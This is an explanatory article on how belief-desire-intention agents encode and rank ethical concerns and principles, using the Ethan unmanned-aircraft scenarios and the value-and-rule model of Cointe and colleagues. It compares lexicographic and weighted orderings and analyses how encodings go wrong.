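# Ethical reasoning in BDI agents with ranked principles

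## What a BDI agent is and where ethical choice enters

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a computer program that decides what to do using three explicit stores. Its beliefs are its information about itself and its surroundings, its desires are its goals, and its intentions are the goals and plans it has committed to. By the mid-1990s, engineers had used such agents for air-traffic management, fault diagnosis on the space shuttle, telecommunications networks and simulated air combat. To give such an agent explicit ethics, a programmer adds a fourth store that lists ethical considerations in order of importance, and makes the program consult it when choosing between courses of action.

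Machine ethics is the study of programs that reason explicitly about right and wrong. Researchers disagree about which moral theory a machine should follow, but those who work on BDI agents mostly don't try to settle this. They take someone's ranking of principles as given, and study how a program can act on it and how other people could check that it does.

### Why three stores

The division comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. In *Two Faces of Intention*, he rejected an approach that treated an intention as a combination of beliefs and desires. On that approach, a traveller intends to catch the 5:40 train because she wants to get home and believes the train will take her there. Bratman argued that people settle on plans in advance, sometimes between options that their beliefs and desires make equally attractive, and that the plan then guides what they do next. If the 5:50 would suit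 the traveller equally well, her beliefs and desires cannot explain why she is now walking to the platform for the 5:40, but her having settled on that train can. Bratman (1987) developed the idea into a planning theory, in which intentions are elements of partial plans that organise what people do over time and with one another.

Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, gave an engineering argument for the same three parts. Their example is a system that sequences aircraft arriving at an airport. It needs beliefs because no single reading covers the whole wind field, so it has to store what it has gathered. It needs desires because it has several objectives (land one flight at 19:00, land another at 19:01, keep the runway as busy as possible) and may not be able to achieve them all.

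The program also needs intentions because the wind can change while it is computing a landing sequence or while the aircraft are flying it. Under classical decision theory, the program must choose again after every change, which uses up time it could spend acting. A conventional program runs its chosen procedure to the end, whatever happens meanwhile. Rao and Georgeff instead have the program store its current choice as an intention and reconsider it only when something significant changes. In OASIS, a system then on trial at Sydney airport, the sequencing agent kept to its schedule until it believed either that all the aircraft had landed or that the next one could no longer make its assigned time. A wind shift that left every arrival time achievable did not trigger a new calculation.

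The mental vocabulary can mislead, because working BDI systems tend to treat beliefs, desires and intentions as data structures (Rao, 1996). An agent "believes" that its brakes have failed when its database records that they have, and the record may be false. Rao and Georgeff also allowed the running agent only simple facts about the present state of the world, and excluded general logical proof because there is no limit on how long a proof can take. Desires may conflict with one another, but Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, require them to be consistent before the agent adopts them for active pursuit as intentions.

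### One turn of the decision cycle

A BDI agent acts by means of plans, which in most BDI languages a programmer writes beforehand. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, give a small one for an unmanned aircraft that is lining up to take off. It comes from Ethan, their BDI language for agents with ethical policies:

```
+!missionComplete : { B polled(veh), B all_well, B route(R) } ← enactRoute(R);
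```

The part before the colon is the trigger, the event that makes the agent consider the plan. The plus sign marks an addition and the exclamation mark a goal, so this plan becomes a candidate when the agent acquires the goal of completing its mission. The part in braces is the condition, which programmers usually call the guard. Each B tests whether the agent holds a particular belief, in this case that it has polled the vehicle's sensors, that all is well, and that it has a route. The capital R is a variable, which the interpreter (the software that runs the agent's code) fills with a route from the agent's beliefs. The part after the arrow is the body, the list of steps to carry out. The only step here sends the route to the control system that steers the aircraft.

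Now take the aircraft through one turn of the cycle.

1. The agent perceives. It collects readings from its sensors and messages from other software, including, in this case, the name of a route from a route planner.
2. It updates its beliefs by adding the route to its database. No sensor reports that all is well. The agent derives that belief by a rule: if the database contains no entry that the brakes have failed, all is well.
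3. It finds the applicable plans, meaning every plan whose trigger matches the current goal and whose condition its beliefs satisfy.
4. It selects one of them and adds the steps in the body to its intentions.
5. It executes a step, and then goes back to look at the world again.

In step 2, the agent treats anything it has not recorded as false, which can undermine every later step. If the sensors miss a brake failure, the agent believes nothing is wrong. No ranking of ethical considerations can correct this, because the agent applies the ranking to the situation it believes it is in. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), Dennis, Fisher and their colleagues therefore claim to prove about Ethan only that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan to the best of its beliefs.

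In normal operation, step 4 has at most one plan to select. The take-off program has three plans for completing the mission, and their conditions are mutually exclusive. One applies before the agent has polled the sensors, another when it has polled them but has no route, and the plan above when it has polled them and has a route. If the brakes fail, the agent can no longer derive that all is well, so the plans it was relying on no longer apply. A planner outside the agent then supplies three replacements: turn left off the runway, turn right off the runway, or continue straight on. All three have the same trigger, the goal of completing the mission, and the same condition, a belief that the brakes have failed completely. The selection step must therefore choose among them, and it can use a ranking to do so.

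Selection is the only step at which the agent has all its options together. A programmer could instead put the ethics in a plan's conditions, for instance by allowing a right turn only if nobody is standing to the right of the runway. But the agent checks a condition against its beliefs about the world, not against the other available plans. A condition can express "never turn right if somebody is there". To express "turn right only if the other routes are worse", the programmer would have to foresee the other routes and write them into the test, and in an emergency the planner supplies those routes after the program has been written.

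BDI theory leaves the choice among candidate actions rather open. Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues (2017), in *Models for ethical autonomous agents*, report a complaint by Helder Coelho and Antônio Carlos da Rocha Costa that the model describes how desires become intentions but hardly examines this choice. Designers of BDI languages have let programmers supply their own selection methods. In Jason, one of the most widely used of these languages, a programmer can annotate plans and replace the standard selection function with one that reads the annotations. An ethical ranking can be added this way with little change to the rest of the agent.

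All this assumes that the options exist as separate, labelled items, but many newer agents are built around a language model. Agiollo and Omicini describe designs in which the agent's picture of the world is a body of text, which a model processes to arrive at an action. They worry that developers now consider explicit beliefs and goals unnecessary. Such an agent may have no list of applicable plans for a ranking to sort, unless somebody builds one. Some researchers are trying to combine the two approaches. For example, *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) presents a formal vocabulary for beliefs, desires and intentions and tests it together with language models.

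### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint removes an option no matter how bad the others are, while a soft constraint only counts against it, so the agent may still choose it when every alternative is worse.

The best-known hard constraints in machine ethics come from Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech, which designed an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes the governor as a module separate from the system that plans the attack. It intercepts any proposal to use lethal force, gathers evidence about the situation in logical form, and vetoes the proposal if it breaches even one of a list of prohibitions and obligations. If the proposal passes, the governor then looks for the combination of weapon, targeting pattern and release position that best balances the chance of hitting the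 target against the harm to bystanders.

One argument for treating machines this strictly, which Dennis and colleagues attribute to the philosopher Matteo Turilli, is that people can disregard an ethical norm and face the penalty, but machines are insensitive to penalties, so their norms have to block the act beforehand. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, also points out that if a system satisfies a constraint, its designer can be mathematically certain that it will never reach the forbidden state. This is especially valuable when that state is something as grave as a massacre. But Nallur also finds that such guarantees become hard to achieve when rules contradict one another, and that designers cannot write rules for situations they have not anticipated.

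The aircraft without brakes shows the difficulty with absolute prohibitions. Turning left risks damaging the aircraft and the runway lights, turning right risks damaging the aircraft and hitting a member of the airport staff, and continuing risks hitting another aircraft with people on board. If all these outcomes are absolutely forbidden, the agent has no plan left, though the aircraft is still moving. Whether a veto is workable seems to depend largely on whether doing nothing is safe. An agent controlling a weapon can nearly always hold fire, so a veto leaves it an acceptable option, but an agent controlling a vehicle at speed often has no such option.

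Dennis and colleagues therefore keep the governor's check before each action but make the constraints soft. They place the check inside the agent, at plan selection, and let the agent violate an ethical concern only when none of its other options is more ethical. People expect the same of a human pilot, who should follow the Rules of the Air but break them to save a life. In Ethan every concern is in force the whole time, so an aircraft that cannot avoid damaging itself still has to avoid hitting people if it can. These concerns differ from the "contrary-to-duty" obligations that philosophers have studied, which come into force only once someone has breached another duty.

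A designer who uses soft constraints cannot guarantee that the aircraft will never hit anyone, only that it won't do so unless it believes every other available plan is at least as bad. How reassuring this is depends on how the principles are ranked and on whether the planner has offered any decent options.

### Ranking concerns and ranking principles

Researchers have given two answers to the question of what the ranking should contain, and a distinction from moral philosophy helps to show how they differ. A theory of the good consists of moral values and moral rules, such as "lying is evil", for judging whether behaviour is good or bad. A theory of the right supplies criteria for recognising an option that is fair, or at least acceptable, in light of needs, desires and abilities. *Ethical Judgment of Agents’ Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2016) illustrates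 the difference with a starving orphan who steals an apple from a supermarket. The theft is immoral under a theory of the good, but some philosophers hold that it is acceptable under a theory of the right.

One approach is to rank concerns, which are outcomes the agent should avoid, and give worse violations higher numbers. Suppose stealing has rank 1 and letting a child starve has rank 2. If the agent must either take the apple or let the child starve, and it prefers the less serious violation, it takes the apple.

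The other approach is to rank principles, which are tests drawn from moral theories that an action either passes or fails. Under one simple principle from Cointe and colleagues, the agent should do whatever is possible and supported by a moral rule or a desire. Under another, it should avoid whatever a moral rule forbids. The theft passes the first test, because the orphan wants to eat, but fails the second. Going hungry fails the first, if no rule or desire supports it, and passes the second. People on both sides of the orphan's dilemma can then agree that stealing is bad and that hunger is real, while disagreeing about which test to rank first.

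The two methods can reach the same verdict, and in a case this small it is easy to set the orders so that they do. But ranked principles can express a wider range of moral ideas. An agent that ranks concerns always follows one theory of the right, "choose the least grave violation", so moral views can differ only in the list of concerns and its order. Some moral ideas are hard to express that way. Under the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, it matters whether a harm is the means to a good end or only a side effect of it. This depends on how an outcome comes about, so the doctrine works as a test on actions and could hardly be listed as one more outcome. Ranked principles can accommodate it, but they require more machinery, because the agent has to establish which actions are possible, which are desired and which are moral before it can apply any test.

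Inconsistent terminology can mislead anyone who reads across this literature. Dennis and Fisher remark in their survey that authors use "ethical principle" widely but inconsistently, and they themselves apply the term to the items in Ethan's ranking, which the Ethan paper mostly calls concerns.

Each method follows fairly directly from what its inventors wanted. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher, Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster, at the University of Liverpool, built Ethan with the certification of unmanned aircraft in mind. Regulators assume that a human pilot has ordinary ethical standards, but a manufacturer must provide evidence that a program will keep to them. A short list of observable outcomes makes that evidence easier to produce.

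Nicolas Cointe, Grégory Bonnet and Olivier Boissier designed their ethical judgement process for settings where agents with different goals and ethics must interact. An agent must judge another's conduct to decide whether to collaborate with it or punish it. By separating the good from the right, the agent can tell whether they disagree about what is bad or about what to do when something bad is unavoidable.

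These aims also affect how often the agent makes an ethical choice. Dennis and colleagues assume that the agent's ordinary plans are ethical by default, having verified them against the Rules of the Air, and their agent uses the ranking when those plans run out or fail. Cointe and colleagues do not make this assumption, and their agent assesses every action it considers in the same way.

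## Writing down concerns, values, rules and principles

Before an agent can rank anything, someone has to write its ethics in a form it can compare with its beliefs. "Do not harm people" is not in that form. A program that controls an aircraft can check whether it believes someone is standing to the right of the runway, but its sensors do not report harm. Turning the rule into checks like this involves moral choices, some of which designers can make without noticing.

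### Concerns in Ethan

Dennis and colleagues start from four general concerns for a civilian unmanned aircraft, which are that it should not harm people, harm animals, damage itself or damage property. They call such concerns "formal", a term from moral philosophy, because they apply in many situations without referring to a specific one. A "substantive" concern is a formal concern applied to a particular context. For example, moving ten metres to the left may harm someone when the aircraft is on the ground but be harmless in the air, so somebody has to tell the agent which outcomes would breach the formal concern in each context.

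Ethan stores a substantive concern as an entry E(c, φ, i). The letter c stands for the context. The Greek letter φ (phi) stands for a concrete outcome that the agent could observe and that would breach a formal concern in that context. The rank, i, is a whole number, starting at 1 for the least serious breach. For the aircraft whose brakes fail as it lines up for take-off, the entries are, in words:

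```
E(lining up, damage to own aircraft, 1)
E(lining up, collision with airport hardware, 2)
E(lining up, collision with people, 3)
E(lining up, collision with a manned aircraft, 4)
```

Each phase of flight is a context, and the agent holds its current phase as a belief. If a sensor reports another aircraft approaching head-on, the agent replaces its belief that it is cruising with a belief that it is avoiding a collision, and a different list then applies. Entries in a list can be legal rules as well as physical harms. The collision-avoidance list includes two of the Rules of the Air, both at rank 2. One requires a right turn, and the other requires a height of at least 500 feet.

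The line-up list also contains judgements that the formal concerns don't settle. The formal list has one concern about people, but the line-up list has separate entries for hitting people and hitting a manned aircraft, and ranks hitting the aircraft as worse, presumably because several people may be on board. More surprisingly, the formal order ranks damage to the aircraft as worse than damage to other property, and the line-up list reverses this. There may be a good reason, such as other flights needing the runway lights, but the agent has no record of one because Ethan stores the substantive concerns without their links to the formal concerns behind them.

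No entry mentions an action. When the agent requests new plans from the external planner, it sends the relevant concerns, and the planner marks each plan with any it might violate. The marks don't show how serious or how likely a violation is, so scraping one runway light counts the same as flattening a row of them, and a slight risk counts the same as a near certainty.

Ethan also doesn't distinguish between doing harm and allowing it. Dennis and Fisher's *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) repeats the definition from the 2016 version of the Ethan work, under which an agent considers it unethical to "allow or cause" a given outcome. Someone who thinks killing is worse than letting die would have to write the two as separate outcomes.

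### Values and moral rules

In the ethical judgement process, the designer writes down separately which value an action expresses and whether that value is good. An agent might hold that giving to the poor is generous and that generosity is good. Another agent could agree about which acts are generous but attach no importance to generosity.

A value support is the statement that links an action to a value. It is a pair ⟨s, v⟩, in which v is a moral value and s is the thing that supports it. The support s is itself a pair ⟨a, w⟩, made up of an action and a situation, and the situation is a set of beliefs and desires. Cointe and colleagues give these examples:

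```
⟨⟨give(α), {belief(poor(α))}⟩, generosity⟩
⟨⟨tell(α, φ), {belief(φ)}⟩, honesty⟩
```

Here α (alpha) stands for any agent, and φ for any statement, not for an outcome as in Ethan. Giving to someone promotes generosity if the giver believes the recipient is poor. Telling someone something promotes honesty if the speaker believes what they say.

Honesty is hard to define. Cointe and colleagues distinguish two requirements. The first is not to say what conflicts with one's beliefs, which rules out lying. The second is to tell people what one believes when they believe something else, which rules out lying by omission. The paper offers the honesty pair above as a version of the ban on lying, but the pair gives no credit for honesty to an agent that keeps silent, even though that agent never lies. To cover omissions, the designer would need a further support whose situation includes a belief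 about what the listener believes.

A support can also count against a value. In *Multi-Agent Based Ethical Asset Management*, Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier program agents that trade shares. One of their supports links "not carefulness" to buying an asset whose price is too volatile.

The moral rules determine whether any of this is good or bad. A moral rule is a triple ⟨w, o, m⟩, where w is a situation, o is the object that the rule evaluates, and m is a valuation such as "immoral". The object has one slot for an action and one for a value, and an underscore marks a slot left open.

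```
⟨{human(α)}, ⟨kill(α), _⟩, immoral⟩
⟨{liar(α)}, ⟨_, honesty⟩, quite good⟩
```

The rule about killing applies whatever value the killing might promote. The rule about liars applies to any action that promotes honesty when the agent believes it is dealing with a liar. Suppose a known liar asks about a shop that the agent believes is shut. According to the value support, telling the liar that the shop is shut promotes honesty, and the moral rule classes honesty with a liar as quite good. Neither statement mentions shops, so the designer didn't have to foresee the question.

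The designer must still decide where each condition belongs. In the generosity pair, a gift is generous only if the recipient is poor. In Cointe and colleagues' demonstration program about Robin Hood, any gift to another agent is generous, and the poverty condition is in the moral rule instead. A gift to Paul, who is poor, is acceptable in both versions. A gift to the rich Prince John is not generous under the pair, but in the program it is generous and not moral. The difference could matter when one agent has to explain itself to another.

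Agents need a common vocabulary to compare verdicts, so the model includes a shared ontology containing the names of the values and a scale of valuations. The scale can have two points, such as good and evil, or be continuous. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2017) explain in *Jugement éthique dans le processus de décision d’un agent BDI* that agents share this ontology but not their value supports and moral rules, because these may depend on social and cultural background. Two agents can therefore both use the word "generosity" but disagree about which acts are generous.

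The vocabulary can also have levels. The share-trading agents treat promoting renewable energy, environmental reporting and fighting climate change as subvalues of "environment", and whatever supports a subvalue also supports the broader value.

### Virtues, duties and consequences

Moral philosophers disagree about whether to judge conduct by virtues, duties or results, and Cointe and colleagues intend the same triple to serve all three approaches. For virtues, the designer writes general rules that name a value without specifying an action, such as "being generous is good". For duties, the rules describe actions and circumstances as precisely as possible. Their example is from the code of the Society of Professional Journalists, which requires journalists to refuse favoured treatment to advertisers and donors.

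The designer expresses consequences through both general and specific rules about states of the world and the results of actions. The example is an article of the French code of medical ethics that requires physicians to avoid acts likely to discredit the profession, even when off duty. In the finance version, the example rule is that investing in a company that will practise animal testing is not moral.

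Rules about consequences seem to fit the triple least well, since it contains a situation, an action and a value but no result. The designer can express a forecast as a belief (that the company will test on animals) or use the list of consequences that the agent stores for each action. Such lists can be crude. In the Robin Hood program, a gift makes the recipient rich and the giver poor, whatever its size, so a rule that evaluated giving by its results would treat even a small gift as having those effects.

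### A principle as a pass-or-fail test

Value supports and moral rules tell the agent which actions are moral. Cointe and colleagues write the ethical principles that draw on this as functions. Each has the same signature, meaning the kinds of input it takes and the kind of output it returns:

p : 2^A × 2^B × 2^D × 2^MR × 2^V → {⊤, ⊥}

The letters stand for the agent's actions (A), beliefs (B), desires (D), moral rules (MR) and moral values (V). The expression 2^A means the collection of all possible sets of actions, so the function takes a set of actions, a set of beliefs and so on. An action either passes (⊤) or fails (⊥).

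The strictest principle in the Robin Hood program, "perfAct", passes an action if it is possible, the agent desires it and has no desire against it, and it is moral and not also immoral. The double checks matter because an agent can want to do something but not want its consequences, and one moral rule can approve of an action that another condemns. A more permissive principle doesn't require the action to be moral, only possible, desired and not immoral.

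The signature has no separate input for the intention behind an action or for how a harm is caused. The doctrine of double effect depends on both, so a designer who wants to write it has to encode them in the beliefs or in the descriptions of the actions. Cointe and colleagues describe their principles as naive and say that capturing the range of theories in philosophy will require more precise definitions.

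### Comparing the two encodings

Ethan requires less from the designer than the ethical judgement process does. The designer lists the outcomes for each context and gives each outcome a number. The ethical judgement process needs a vocabulary, value supports, moral rules, a description of every action's conditions and consequences, and an ordered set of principles.

The shorter list requires the planner to identify which plans risk which outcomes. If the planner does this correctly, an Ethan agent in an emergency can evaluate a route that nobody had thought of when the program was written. By contrast, value supports and many moral rules name actions, so an agent that relies on them may have no statement connecting a new action to any value, even if the connection would be obvious to a person.

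The longer encoding gives better explanations. An Ethan agent can report that it turned left because turning right risked hitting somebody, at rank 3. If an investigator asks why a person outranks a runway light, it can only cite the numbers. With the longer encoding, Robin Hood can report that giving to Paul is generous, that Paul is poor, that generosity to the poor is moral, and that the gift therefore satisfies a given principle. Cointe and colleagues leave simulated emotions out of their model partly so that people can check a decision afterwards by examining the reasoning. However, Robin Hood has no argument for the rule about generosity to the poor, which the designer put in.

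Both encodings lose information about degree. An Ethan mark cannot carry a valuation such as "quite good". A moral rule can, but *Ethics and autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2017) defines the moral actions as those that satisfy at least one moral rule. An action rated quite good under one rule therefore goes into the same set as an action strongly recommended under ten, and a principle that uses only the set cannot distinguish them.

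### How encoding goes wrong

Some errors are clerical. Dennis and colleagues give higher numbers to worse breaches in their text and in their program for the head-on encounter. Their printed program for the aircraft without brakes reverses this order, with damage to the agent's own aircraft at 4 and collision with a manned aircraft at 1. An agent that treated higher numbers as worse would carry straight on towards the manned aircraft. Dennis and colleagues report that their agent turned left, so the error is probably only in the printed version, but a reader could not detect it from the entries alone.

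An omitted outcome is harder to detect than a wrong number. The formal concerns include animals, but the line-up list does not. If a deer stood to the left of the runway, the planner could not mark the left turn with a concern about animals, so the agent would compare the routes as though the deer were not there.

Lists can also be too coarse. In one scenario, an aircraft is low on fuel and can land in a field with overhead power lines or on an empty public road. In the original version, both options risk damaging critical infrastructure and break the 500-foot rule, but the field also risks damage to the aircraft and to objects on the ground, so the agent prefers the road. When Dennis and Fisher retell the scenario using only the four formal concerns, both options violate only "do not damage property", so the agent has no ethical reason to prefer the road.

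The ethical judgement process has a similar problem. Cointe and colleagues distinguish an action that the agent knows to be morally indifferent, which they call "amoral", from one about which it has no moral knowledge. But the principle that accepts any possible, desired and not immoral action does not make this distinction. As they program it, an action counts as not immoral whenever the agent cannot derive that it is immoral, so a harmful action that no rule mentions passes this test. The aircraft makes the same kind of mistake when it assumes its brakes work because no failure is on record.

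Designers can also fail to foresee a context. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, by Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, describes a smart home that controls its own lights. Having the lights off scores 1 because it saves electricity. Poor visibility scores −10 in the evening but 0 at night, when people don't need to see. If the designer had not separated night from evening, switching the lights off would always score −9 after dark, and they would stay on while everyone slept.

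Dennis and colleagues assume that the designer knows all the contexts and that the aircraft is in only one at a time. If the aircraft entered a phase of flight for which nobody had written entries, the agent would have no concerns to send to the planner. The planner would return every plan unmarked, so the agent would consider them all equally ethical.

Overlapping contexts cause a different difficulty. Suppose one context ranks outcome φ1 at 1 and φ2 at 2, while another ranks φ1 at 1 and φ3 at 2. If an aircraft is in both contexts at once, the rankings don't determine whether φ2 or φ3 is worse, because neither context ranks both outcomes.

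For unknown contexts, Dennis and colleagues suggest, as future work, a second agent that represents the place the aircraft is entering. The aircraft would send this agent the formal concerns and receive the matching substantive ones, while keeping its own ranking private. Both agents would need to understand "harm" in the same way, and the lack of such a shared understanding is a large part of the problem that substantive concerns were meant to solve.

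An encoding can contradict itself even in a case the designer foresaw. The share-trading agents believe that EDF, the French national energy company, produces nuclear energy. In the value supports that Cointe and colleagues list, buying shares in a nuclear producer goes against promoting renewable energy but agrees with fighting climate change. Both are subvalues of "environment", and the agents consider it moral to act in line with that value. They therefore conclude that trading EDF shares is both moral and immoral.

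This contradiction may not be an error. Environmentalists disagree about nuclear power, and a designer who deleted one of the supports would be taking a side without saying so. Cointe and colleagues treat the contradiction as the reason an agent needs ethical principles in addition to values and rules. In their experiment, every principle the agents used ruled out immoral actions, so the agents never traded EDF shares. However large the designer believed the climate benefit to be, it could not outweigh the objection.

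In the same example, the prose describes "trading" shares, but the printed supports for nuclear producers cover only buying, and the one for companies with an environmental label covers only selling. The full program presumably contains the missing cases, since the agents did not sell EDF shares either. A designer who copied only the printed lines would build an agent whose values did not count against selling them.

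Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home that failed in a fire even though every line of its encoding looked reasonable. The home could switch on the lights and tell people to evacuate, and it applied the doctrine of double effect. Its model scored having the lights on at −1, because they use electricity, and people being safe at 10. When a fire broke out in the dark, people needed the lights on to see their way out. But the doctrine forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one, and the −1 made having the lights on a bad consequence, so the home did not evacuate people.

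The size of the benefit made no difference, because that condition does not involve weighing the good against the bad. The model also fails Dennis and Fisher's condition that no intended consequence may have a negative score, because it records the lights being on as an intended consequence of switching them on.

The researchers who built the system could not agree on what to do about it. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards recording the use of electricity as a further consequence of the lights being on. The lights would then have no negative score, and the electricity use would not be a means to anyone's safety. The physical facts and the total score would stay the same, but the objection to using the lights would disappear. They conclude that it isn't enough for the people affected to read and approve an encoding, since someone could agree with every line of this one without noticing that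 the house would fail to evacuate its occupants.

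## Ranking concerns and choosing the least bad plan

The external planner gives an Ethan agent several plans, each with a list of the concerns it might violate. The agent compares the plans by their gravest violations first. If one plan's worst violation is less grave than another's, it is the more ethical plan, however many lesser concerns it violates. If their worst violations have the same rank, the agent compares how many violations each plan has at that rank, and if those numbers match too, it moves down to the next rank. This is a lexicographic comparison, like the ordering of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same.

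### The rule and its wording

In the original Ethan paper, Dennis and colleagues define the order with two clauses. Call the plans p1 and p2, and let S1 and S2 be the sets of concerns they violate. Then p1 is more ethical than p2 if at least one of these clauses holds:

1. S2 contains a concern that outranks every concern in S1.
2. There is a rank i at which S1 contains fewer concerns than S2, and for each concern in S1 ranked above i, S2 contains exactly one concern of the same rank.

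If neither plan is more ethical than the other, they are equally ethical.

The rule is easier to apply as a comparison of counts. Write n(k, p) for the number of concerns of rank k that plan p violates. Then p1 is more ethical than p2 if, for some rank i:

```
n(i, p1) < n(i, p2)
n(k, p1) = n(k, p2)   for every rank k above i
```

A plan that violates nothing has a count of zero at every rank, so no other plan can beat it.

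The printed definition differs from the version above in two places. Its first clause compares S2 with itself, which can't be right, because no concern outranks itself. Dennis and colleagues must have meant S1. The slip is harmless, since the second clause covers the same cases. If p2's worst violation outranks everything in S1, then p1 has fewer violations than p2 at that rank, namely none, and neither plan has any at higher ranks.

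The words "exactly one" cause more trouble when several concerns share a rank. Suppose one plan violates two concerns of rank 4, written {4,4}, and another violates one of rank 4 and one of rank 1, written {4,1}. The plan {4,1} is more ethical because it has fewer violations at rank 4. But the definition also makes {4,4} more ethical than {4,1}, because {4,4} has fewer violations at rank 1 and, for each of its rank-4 concerns, {4,1} has exactly one. The definition also makes {4,4} and {4,4,1} equally ethical, although the second plan has the same violations as the first plus one of rank 1.

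Dennis and colleagues probably meant that the agent should pair the concerns off one to one, which amounts to comparing counts. None of their scenarios exposes the fault. Only one scenario has two concerns of the same rank, and that rank is the lowest on its list, so the agent has no lower-ranked concerns to compare wrongly.

Later descriptions of Ethan leave some doubt about how it handles shared ranks. Dennis and Fisher, who refer readers to the 2016 article for the full ordering, write that the agent favours plans with the fewest violations "both in number and in gravity". This doesn't settle whether number or gravity comes first after a tie. Dennis's later talk *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, which cites the same article, settles this differently from the original definition. Under its rule, the agent ignores the concerns that both plans violate and compares the worst of the rest.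 If these are equally bad, the plan with more violations in total is worse.

Suppose two concerns, hitting a power line and hitting a gas main, both have rank 4. The first plan hits the power line and an object of rank 3. The second hits the gas main and violates two other concerns, of ranks 2 and 1. Under the original definition, the agent prefers the second plan, because the plans tie at rank 4 and only the first has a violation at rank 3. Under the rule in the talk, it prefers the first plan, because that plan has two violations and the second has three. The two rules agree whenever every concern has its own rank, and on all the published aircraft scenarios. A designer who gives several concerns the same rank would need to know which rule the software follows.

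### Three aircraft in difficulty

Dennis and colleagues developed their scenarios in discussion with a retired Royal Air Force fast-jet navigator and a private pilot. In each scenario, the aircraft has run out of ordinary plans and the planner returns three options.

| Scenario | Option | Ranks violated | Ethan's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake failure | Turn left | 2, 1 | best |
| | Turn right | 3, 1 | second |
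| | Continue straight on | 4 | worst |
| Erratic intruder | Turn left | 2 | best |
| | Return to base | 4 | second |
| | Emergency landing | 4, 3, 2 | worst |
| Low fuel | Land on an empty public road | 4, 2 | best |
| | Land in a field with power lines | 4, 3, 2, 1 | second |
| | Land in a field with people | 5, 2 | worst |

The aircraft without brakes turns left, accepting damage to itself and to the runway lights. Continuing straight violates only one concern, while each turn violates two, so an agent that only counted violations would continue towards the manned aircraft. The ranking prevents this because a collision with a manned aircraft has rank 4, and neither turn risks anything above rank 3.

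In the second scenario, another aircraft approaches head-on. Its pilot may be malicious or just badly trained. The agent turns right, as the Rules of the Air require, but the intruder keeps coming. Ethan excludes any plan that the agent has already tried for its current goal, and the programmer supplied no other way of avoiding a collision, so the agent calls the planner. The agent first picks the left turn, which breaks only the right-turn rule, but the intruder matches that turn as well. The agent then returns to base, even though this risks a collision with an aircraft, which is a rank 4 concern. This manoeuvre succeeds.

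The ranking therefore gives the agent a list of fallbacks as well as a first choice. If the better plans fail, the agent can end up taking a plan with a rank-4 violation without having made any mistake. An investigator who looked only at the last manoeuvre could easily misjudge the agent's decision.

In the low-fuel scenario, the agent ranks the road first, the field with power lines second, and the field with people last. Dennis and Fisher's retelling adds an empty field, which the agent can choose without violating any principle, so it uses the road only if that field is unavailable.

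Any sensible rule would prefer landing on the road to landing in the field with power lines, whatever ranks the designer had chosen, because the field violates every concern that the road does and two more. The choice between returning to base and the emergency landing does not depend on the ranks either, for the same reason. Ranking makes a difference only when each plan violates a concern that the other does not. This is true of every pair of options in the brake failure, but in the low-fuel case it is true only when the agent compares the field with people to one of the other two sites.

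### Adding up the ranks

Adding up the ranks of the concerns that each plan violates and choosing the lowest total would be simpler, but it can produce a tie between plans when one violates a worse concern than the other. For the aircraft without brakes, the totals are 3 for turning left, 4 for turning right and 4 for continuing, so the agent still turns left. But if something blocked the left turn, the agent would have no reason to prefer either of the other routes, although the list ranks hitting a manned aircraft as worse than hitting a person.

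Adding goes further wrong when fuel is low:

| Landing site | Ranks violated | Ethan's order | Sum of ranks | Sum of 2 to the power of each rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public road | 4, 2 | best | 6 | 20 |
| Field with power lines | 4, 3, 2, 1 | second | 10 | 30 |
| Field with people | 5, 2 | worst | 7 | 36 |

With the road clear, the sum of ranks also selects the road. If traffic closed it, an agent that added up ranks would land among the people, with a total of 7, rather than on the power lines, with a total of 10. The three lesser concerns, ranked 3, 2 and 1, together outweigh the gap between people and infrastructure, though nobody decided that they should. The designer chose 5 to show that hitting people is the least acceptable outcome, but adding the ranks treats it as an amount.

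The last column restores Ethan's order by giving a concern of rank i the weight 2^i, so that each weight is double the one below. The weights of all the ranks below i then add up to

```
2 + 4 + ... + 2^(i−1) = 2^i − 2
```

which is always less than 2^i. However many lower ranks a plan violates, they can't outweigh a single violation at rank i.

This works only if a plan violates at most one concern at each rank. In the intruder scenario, both Rules of the Air have rank 2. A plan that broke both would score 4 + 4 = 8, the same as a plan that hit an object on the ground, which is a rank 3 violation. Under Ethan's order, breaking both rules is better. Powers of 3 solve this, because two violations at rank 2 then score 18 and one at rank 3 scores 27. In general, if a plan can violate up to m concerns at any one rank, powers of m + 1 are enough. Such an m always exists because Ethan's lists are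 finite.

An agent that adds weights can therefore reproduce any of Ethan's rankings, but no Ethan ranking can reproduce weights that let two lesser violations outweigh a graver one. A designer who ranks principles is still weighing harms against each other, and makes the same choices as one who writes very steep weights, so the disagreement is about whether the weights should be that steep.

### A scale read backwards

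A ranking also depends on everyone reading the numbers in the same direction. The printed program for the brake failure reverses the ranks, so turning left violates {4,3}, turning right {4,2} and continuing {1}. An agent that still treated higher numbers as worse would choose to continue toward the manned aircraft first, then to turn right toward the staff member, and last to turn left toward the runway lights.

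The inconsistency is in the listing, not the method. It may come from the notation for comparing concerns. Dennis and colleagues order the formal concerns so that "greater" means more acceptable to violate, which puts property at the top and people at the bottom. Numbering the entries from that order would produce the listing as printed.

Testing might not reveal such an error. If the low-fuel ranks were reversed, from 1 for people to 5 for the agent's own aircraft, the field with people would become the best option. But the road would still beat the field with power lines, because it violates only some of the concerns that the field violates. A tester who offered the agent only those two sites would therefore see it choose correctly. To detect a reversed scale, the tester has to offer two plans that each violate a concern the other doesn't.

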